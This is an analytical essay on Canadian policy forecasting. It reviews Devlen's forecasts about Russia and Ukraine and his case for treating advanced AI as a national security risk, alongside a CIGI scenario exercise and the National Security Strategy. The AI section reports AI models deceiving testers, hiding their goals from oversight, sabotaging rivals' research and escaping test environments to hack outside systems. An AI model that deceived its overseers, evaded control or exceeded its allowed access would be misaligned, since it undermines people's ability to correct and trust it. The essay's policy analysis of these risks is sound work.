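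The policy evaluation model brings forecasters further into the decision. Officials name several options, and forecasters estimate each one's chance of success and compare it with leaving things alone. Officials therefore have to define success precisely enough that a policy can be judged a failure, which Spokojny considers a major improvement. They also get a record to learn from. But the process takes time and draws forecasters into political fights, and officials may resent the intrusion. Researchers have not rigorously tested this kind of conditional forecast either.

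In the decision-making model, every factual claim behind every policy becomes a forecasting question, while decision makers keep the ethical and political judgments. Spokojny thinks this is out of reach for the foreseeable future, but his technique of breaking a policy into steps is still useful. For American weapons to help Ukraine win, for example, the weapons have to arrive, Ukrainians have to learn to use them, enough have to reach the front, and so on. If a plan has five such steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has a 33% chance, which may surprise officials who approve each step separately.

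### The force in Latvia

The policy evaluation model suits a decision such as the size of Canada's force in Latvia. Canada had promised to station up to 2,200 troops there when Carney extended the mission to 2029 in August 2025. Suppose cabinet is considering three options: keep the present number, add 1,000 troops, or keep the number and spend the money on transport and ammunition. (The options and the figures below are invented.)

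The goal is to deter Russia, but forecasts of an attack are hard to test. If one forecaster gives a Russian attack on Latvia before 2030 a 2% chance and another says 1%, and no attack comes, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0001. Showing which forecaster was right would take a huge number of comparable cases. Officials need a nearer goal to forecast, such as whether the whole brigade, including reinforcements from Canada, will assemble within ten days in an exercise before 31 December 2028. If forecasters say 40% under the present plan, 45% with the extra troops and 70% with the transport and ammunition, cabinet learns that troop numbers are not the bottleneck. Officials would still have to judge whether a brigade that assembles in ten days deters Moscow.

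Careless wording can make forecasts misleading about a policy's effects. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a serious crisis with Russia, and that the chance of an attack is 10% in a crisis and 1% otherwise, regardless of how many Canadian troops are in Latvia. Suppose also that cabinet would enlarge the force with 80% probability in a crisis and 20% without one. A good forecaster should then put the chance of an attack at about 6% if Canada enlarges the force and about 2% if it doesn't. The extra troops seem to raise the risk, but they have no effect. The forecasts differ because Canada is more likely to send troops in a crisis. To avoid this problem, officials can ask forecasters to assume that cabinet will choose at random tomorrow.

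After the decision, only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored, because nobody will know how the other two would have turned out. The people who run the exercise therefore need many decisions before they can tell whether it helps. They also need someone outside National Defence to do the scoring, because a department that asked for more troops has an interest in how the result looks.

### How Devlen turns expectations into advice

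Devlen teaches people to forecast with numbers, but none of his main policy texts on Russia and Ukraine for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute from 2021 to 2023 contains a numerical probability. This may reflect what editors and legislators want, but it makes the texts harder to check than his newsletter.

The most substantial example is *Facing the Authoritarian Challenge*, in which Devlen (2021) expected Russia and China to keep aligning their policies for the next decade without entering a formal military alliance. He reasoned that they share an ideology of strong leaders, fear that successful democracies threaten their rule, and believe the West is in decline. He judged the sources of friction between them, including rivalry in Central Asia and Chinese copying of Russian weapons, too weak to matter in the short to medium term.

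He then compared four strategies. Doing nothing assumes that the alignment will soon fall apart. Prying Russia away from China would require concessions big enough to tempt Putin, acceptable to the West, and credible to Putin, who thinks the West is out to get him. Devlen thought no offer could meet all three conditions. He recommended combining the other two. The United States would work selectively to limit the harm from Russian and Chinese cooperation, while a wider group of democracies contained both countries.

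So far the expectation has held up well. China gave Russia crucial economic support after the 2022 invasion but signed no mutual defence treaty. Donald Trump's 2025 summit with Putin in Alaska did not separate the two countries, and Putin attended a military parade in Beijing less than three weeks later. Devlen's advice has held up less well. He counted India among the partners who would contain Russia, although he noted in the same paper that Russia was a leading supplier of India's weapons. After the invasion, India became one of the largest buyers of Russian oil.

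The paper also tests four strategies against a single future, in which the United States leads. Devlen had reason to doubt that future. Before the 2020 election he wanted Canada to plan for every result, and in a later article listed by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute he described a "once-in-a-generation political crisis" in the United States that would last for years. A second scenario, with the United States absent or hostile, would have shown which parts of his containment plan Canada and Europe could carry out alone. In a March 2023 National Post column, which the Macdonald-Laurier Institute republished, he repeated the strategy and added that Canada must spend at least 2% of GDP on defence and invest more in intelligence. Canada has since moved in that direction, under heavy pressure from its allies and events.

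In his writing on Ukraine, Devlen's recommendations follow more closely from his forecasts. Writing on 30 June, Devlen (2022) expected the war to last months and perhaps years, Western unity to come under strain, and the Kremlin to cause an energy crisis in Europe that winter. He called for many more heavy weapons and for Western governments to lock their support into policy and legislation. The second recommendation makes sense only if public attention is going to fade, because governments that were confident they would keep supporting Ukraine would not need to bind themselves in advance.

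The war did last for years, and Russia shut down Nord Stream 1 within about ten weeks. Europe paid high prices for gas but got through the winter. Devlen was less accurate about food. He wrote that Russia was preparing to engineer famine in the Middle East and Africa in the autumn, but in July a deal brokered by Turkey and the UN reopened Ukraine's ports to grain ships. The strain on Western unity came later than he feared. New American aid stalled in Congress from late 2023 until April 2024, roughly the situation his Odysseus advice was meant to prevent.

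Devlen (2023) predicted on 30 March that the war in Ukraine would not end that year, Putin would not lose office, Russia would not use nuclear weapons, Western support would not cease and Russia would not gain significant territory. All five predictions proved right, although the Wagner mercenaries' mutiny in June made the one about Putin look doubtful for a day, and a strict judge could count Russia's capture of the ruined city of Bakhmut as a significant gain.

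In all five forecasts, Devlen predicted that things would stay broadly as they were. Such a prediction is often sensible, but it earns a forecaster little credit unless others expect change. Devlen gave good reasons, such as that wars tend to either end within weeks or last for years. But he used the same unqualified "will not" for a nuclear strike as for a Russian advance. A defence planner would want to know whether he meant a 1% or a 10% risk of a strike, since a 10% risk might justify moving people and equipment out of range.

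In the same article he urged Canada to rethink its defence production, after it had struggled to send Ukraine more than a few tanks and a limited supply of artillery. A new ammunition plant takes years to build, so a minister who expects peace soon has little reason to order one for Ukraine's sake. Devlen's first prediction was that conflict with Russia would drag on for years, and acting on it would have meant signing the contracts that spring.

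## Devlen's case for treating advanced AI as a national security risk

Devlen's 2021 strategy for Russia and China relied on a single future. In August 2026, he accused the Canadian government of planning just as narrowly for artificial intelligence. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, had asked several experts what security benefits and risks Ottawa should consider, because it found that the national AI strategy released in June did not address security and military matters. Devlen's answer, published with those of Matthew da Mota, Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon, is four paragraphs long.

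He called the strategy "a competent document about a narrow problem". In his view, it deals with business adoption, computing power on Canadian soil, supply chains and dependence on foreign cloud services, and it protects Canadians only from privacy breaches and online harms. He wanted it to cover risks that may be irreversible.

*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) largely fits this description. Its targets include raising business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and, by 2031, helping to create up to 250,000 jobs and building a world-leading supercomputer. It mentions that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but lists this fear alongside poor training and low trust as a reason people don't use AI more.

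Other critics made similar complaints. Tae Yeon Eom (2026) wrote in *AI for All, Security for Whom?* that the strategy uses the language of a security document but is structured like an industrial one. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, told reporters that the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found", according to Global News. Devlen overstates his case a little, because the government also promises "strong national AI safety capabilities" and secure government systems, which go beyond privacy and online harms.

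### The four risks

Devlen takes three of his risks from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The first is loss of control, in which capable systems escape human oversight. Developers cannot fully inspect how today's large models arrive at their answers, and researchers have seen some models deceive their testers. A much more capable system might pursue goals that nobody gave it and hide this until it was too late to switch it off.

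Power would become extremely concentrated if whoever first controlled such systems gained an advantage that no rival or electorate could later contest. For example, the leader might use its AI to sabotage competitors' research and so extend its lead.

The race itself could lead to great power war. If AI allowed one state to find another's nuclear missile submarines, the second could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and in a crisis either side might see a reason to strike first.

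Devlen adds catastrophic misuse, a concern he attributes to other writers. His examples are biological weapons made with AI's help and mass political subversion tailored to each individual. An engineered pandemic clearly meets his test of irreversibility, but a propaganda campaign may not, since voters can change their minds again.

He wrote that all of these risks except loss of control could happen before AI exceeds human intelligence. He argued that governments should take them seriously, citing a scenario exercise that the Privy Council Office had helped to run and a statement in which more than thirty MPs and senators called superintelligence a national security priority. The statement, which the advocacy group ControlAI hosts, is evidence of political concern but not of how likely any of the risks is.

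### The scenario exercise

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office held the day-long exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that CIGI built the scenarios by combining five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers (many, two or one). This gave 30 possible futures for 2030, from which they chose five. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches or exceeds people at most or all relevant mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) vastly exceeds them.

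| Scenario for 2030 | AI capability | Who controls the best systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Many companies and countries | Growing misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Many companies and countries | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more companies or states | War |
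| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or state | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody | Human extinction |

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because CIGI favoured extreme scenarios, which governments tend to neglect. The proportion is not an estimate of how likely superintelligence is. CIGI included two scenarios in which people control a superintelligence because some companies and policy makers are counting on such control, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely on short timelines.

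Devlen summarised the exercise as having concluded that "governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, "including the possibility" of AGI or ASI in the coming five years. That range includes a future in which progress stalls, so the conclusion is not a forecast that such systems will arrive by then. They also warn that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of every attendee. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, but that doesn't make the conclusion its official position.

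Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. The 5% is an illustration, not their estimate. Neither they nor Devlen assigns probabilities to the scenarios, although Devlen recommended combining the two in 2020. Their argument supports having a plan, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on it rather than on preparing for other risks, such as a natural pandemic, which is also unlikely in any one year and very damaging.

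Devlen also leaves out part of the report that helps the government's case. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list economic and military decline from slow AI adoption among their security risks, so by the standard of Devlen's own source, a strategy to raise adoption is partly a security policy. But they also list the opposite danger, that people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose their influence, and a target of 60% adoption does nothing to prevent that.

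### Which risks could come first

The report supports Devlen's claim about the timing of two of his three early risks. Misuse is a serious danger even in the stalled scenario, and the chance of war between great powers rises in the Precarious Precipice, before anyone has built AGI.

Concentration of power fits less well. In the Precarious Precipice, companies with the best systems may come to dominate valuable markets, but the permanent tyranny in the report depends on a faction that controls an ASI. A government could use weaker AI to watch its opponents and stay in office, but Devlen's definition requires an advantage that nobody can later contest.

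His exception for loss of control has the opposite problem. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include loss of control over AI agents among the dangers of the Precarious Precipice, and gradual loss of human influence doesn't require superhuman AI either. According to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, an experimental OpenAI model escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into a system at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less than two weeks after that news, Anthropic reported that one of its experimental models had also escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into outside systems.

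These incidents were reversible, and Devlen may have meant only irreversible loss of control. The exception is reasonable on that reading, but then he holds loss of control to a stricter standard than concentration of power. The exception could also lead officials who read his paragraph quickly to leave loss of control until last, even though smaller failures of the same kind have already happened and offer lessons.

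Devlen discussed the subject at greater length on the Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *Inside Policy Talks*, where he interviewed Darren McKee about *Uncontrollable*, McKee's book on the threat of artificial superintelligence. The episode's published description doesn't give either man's arguments, so it shows only that Devlen is interested in the question.

### What Canada can do without a leading laboratory

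Devlen expects readers to object that Canada won't build AGI and so has no need to plan for it. He replies that Canada should "shape the rules and the outcomes while we still can" because it won't build AGI itself. His reply gives Canada a reason to try without showing that it has the means.

Devlen could have replied more simply that governments prepare for pandemics that begin abroad because their own citizens will catch the disease, and that the same reasoning applies to AI. Canada could take several of the measures that Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend without any foreign government's consent. It could harden its computer systems against attack, restrict access to the tools for synthesising biological material, get better at detecting new pathogens, and keep AI out of certain critical decisions. It could also keep paper or other analogue backups in case governments had to shut down much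 of the internet to contain a rogue AI system.

Influencing foreign laboratories is much harder. According to Just Security, American companies are the most likely to develop AGI, and middle powers have little control over that risk. The Government of Canada describes the country as home to one of the world's few frontier model companies, which would give Ottawa one developer to regulate directly. But Forster (2026) points out in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* that Canadian research shaped the industry while the biggest developers grew abroad.

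Branka Marijan, in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, gives the fullest account of the leverage Canada has. She thinks Canada can lead through diplomacy, coalitions and practical rules that reduce risk, but not through scale. She sees promise in the government's plan to expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a partnership with Germany and other like-minded countries, and wants its members to share computing power, research and standards. She also wants Canada to name the international forums it intends to lead, and to discuss military AI with rivals as well as friends, much as the rival superpowers talked to each other during the Cold War.

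Marijan concedes that decisions in Washington and Beijing will shape the future of AI whatever Ottawa does, but her coalition could still draft an agreement for the leading powers to sign later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend much the same to governments outside the leading group, since managing the worst risks probably requires cooperation among all the countries with jurisdiction over the most advanced companies. A tested draft might save months if an accident frightened Washington and Beijing into negotiating, but it would achieve little if they never wanted a deal.

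Canada might also have something to bargain with. In an October article, *Canada’s National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, da Mota (2026) urges the country to build on its strengths and create "chokepoints and levers" that improve its position with allies. His examples, AI for defence and quantum computer manufacturing, matter little to a company training a large language model, but electricity and a cold climate might matter more. If foreign developers wanted to train their models in Canadian data centres, Ottawa could require safety tests in return, though a company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere.

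Even slight influence could be worth paying for. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance over the next five years of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in Canada, and that Canadian diplomacy lowers this chance to 0.999%. In a country of about 41 million people, that reduction of 1 in 100,000 would save about 400 lives on average, more than many safety programmes do. But nobody could tell from experience whether diplomacy had reduced the risk by that much or not at all, so the case for funding it depends on judgment about which countries listen to Canada.

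Devlen also warns that states that treat AI only as a matter of adoption "will be governed by decisions made elsewhere". This has already happened to users outside the United States. Just Security reports that the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous in the wrong hands. Naming all four of Devlen's risks in a Canadian strategy would not have prevented that order, but if Canada had planned for such orders, it might have arranged an alternative supplier.

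### The other answers, and who would do the work

None of the other contributors to the forum discusses AGI or superintelligence, not even da Mota, who co-wrote the report Devlen relies on. Da Mota thinks the greatest danger is that AI will irreversibly damage Canadians' ability to know what is true. He argues that owning more computers would not help, and asks for trusted public research and data stores and for rules on how AI enters public institutions.

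Irish and McMahon call the strategy "a good foundation". They worry about deepfakes, cyberattacks and disinformation, and their first priority is sovereign computing power, which da Mota considers insufficient. Irish is a principal of Pendulum, the consultancy Devlen co-founded, though the forum's biography of Devlen doesn't mention the firm. The connection matters less because she and McMahon make a different argument from his.

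The four overlap on misuse, because the mass political subversion Devlen describes is an extreme version of the disinformation that worries the others. This overlap makes misuse the easiest of his risks to make policy on.

Devlen wants the government to name all four risks as Canadian security interests and give work on them a mandate and a budget, but he doesn't suggest a department or an amount. Public health and cyber agencies could take on much of the work on misuse, and the foreign and defence ministries already think about great power war. Canada's AI safety institute is a natural place for research on loss of control. No existing body is an obvious fit for work on concentration of power. That work is also awkward because a company or government that gains an unassailable lead may well be American, so Canadian officials would have to plan for the dominance of their closest ally.

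### The National Security Strategy

Devlen ended by hoping the long-awaited National Security Strategy would address these issues. When it appeared in October, the Privy Council Office named "frontier AI" (the most advanced systems) among the challenges Canada must withstand, along with great power rivalries, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. This is closer to what Devlen wanted than the June strategy was.

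The remedies in the same passage include reliable intelligence, secure telecommunications and data storage, and semiconductors. These would help Canada keep functioning during a shock, but they wouldn't help anyone control an AI system or stop a race between great powers. The strategy also lists cloud services and AI computing power as capabilities for Canada to build, which was already the approach in June. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026), the plan "focuses on what we can control". That is a sensible rule for spending money, but it tends to leave out dangers that begin in other countries' laboratories.

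Philippe Lagassé (2026), in *Defence in the National Security Plan*, describes the document as deliberately short and says five policies will follow under it, on economic security, foreign affairs, defence, public safety and intelligence. Eye on the Arctic's *Carney government's national security strategy features focus on safeguarding economy* (2026) reported that the foreign affairs policy was due in about a month and the others over the coming months. The foreign affairs policy could include the approach to AI that Marijan wants, and the others could assign the mandates Devlen asked for.

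The government will update the strategy at least every four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026). Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI could be only one or two years away, so on their shortest timeline it would arrive before the first update is due.
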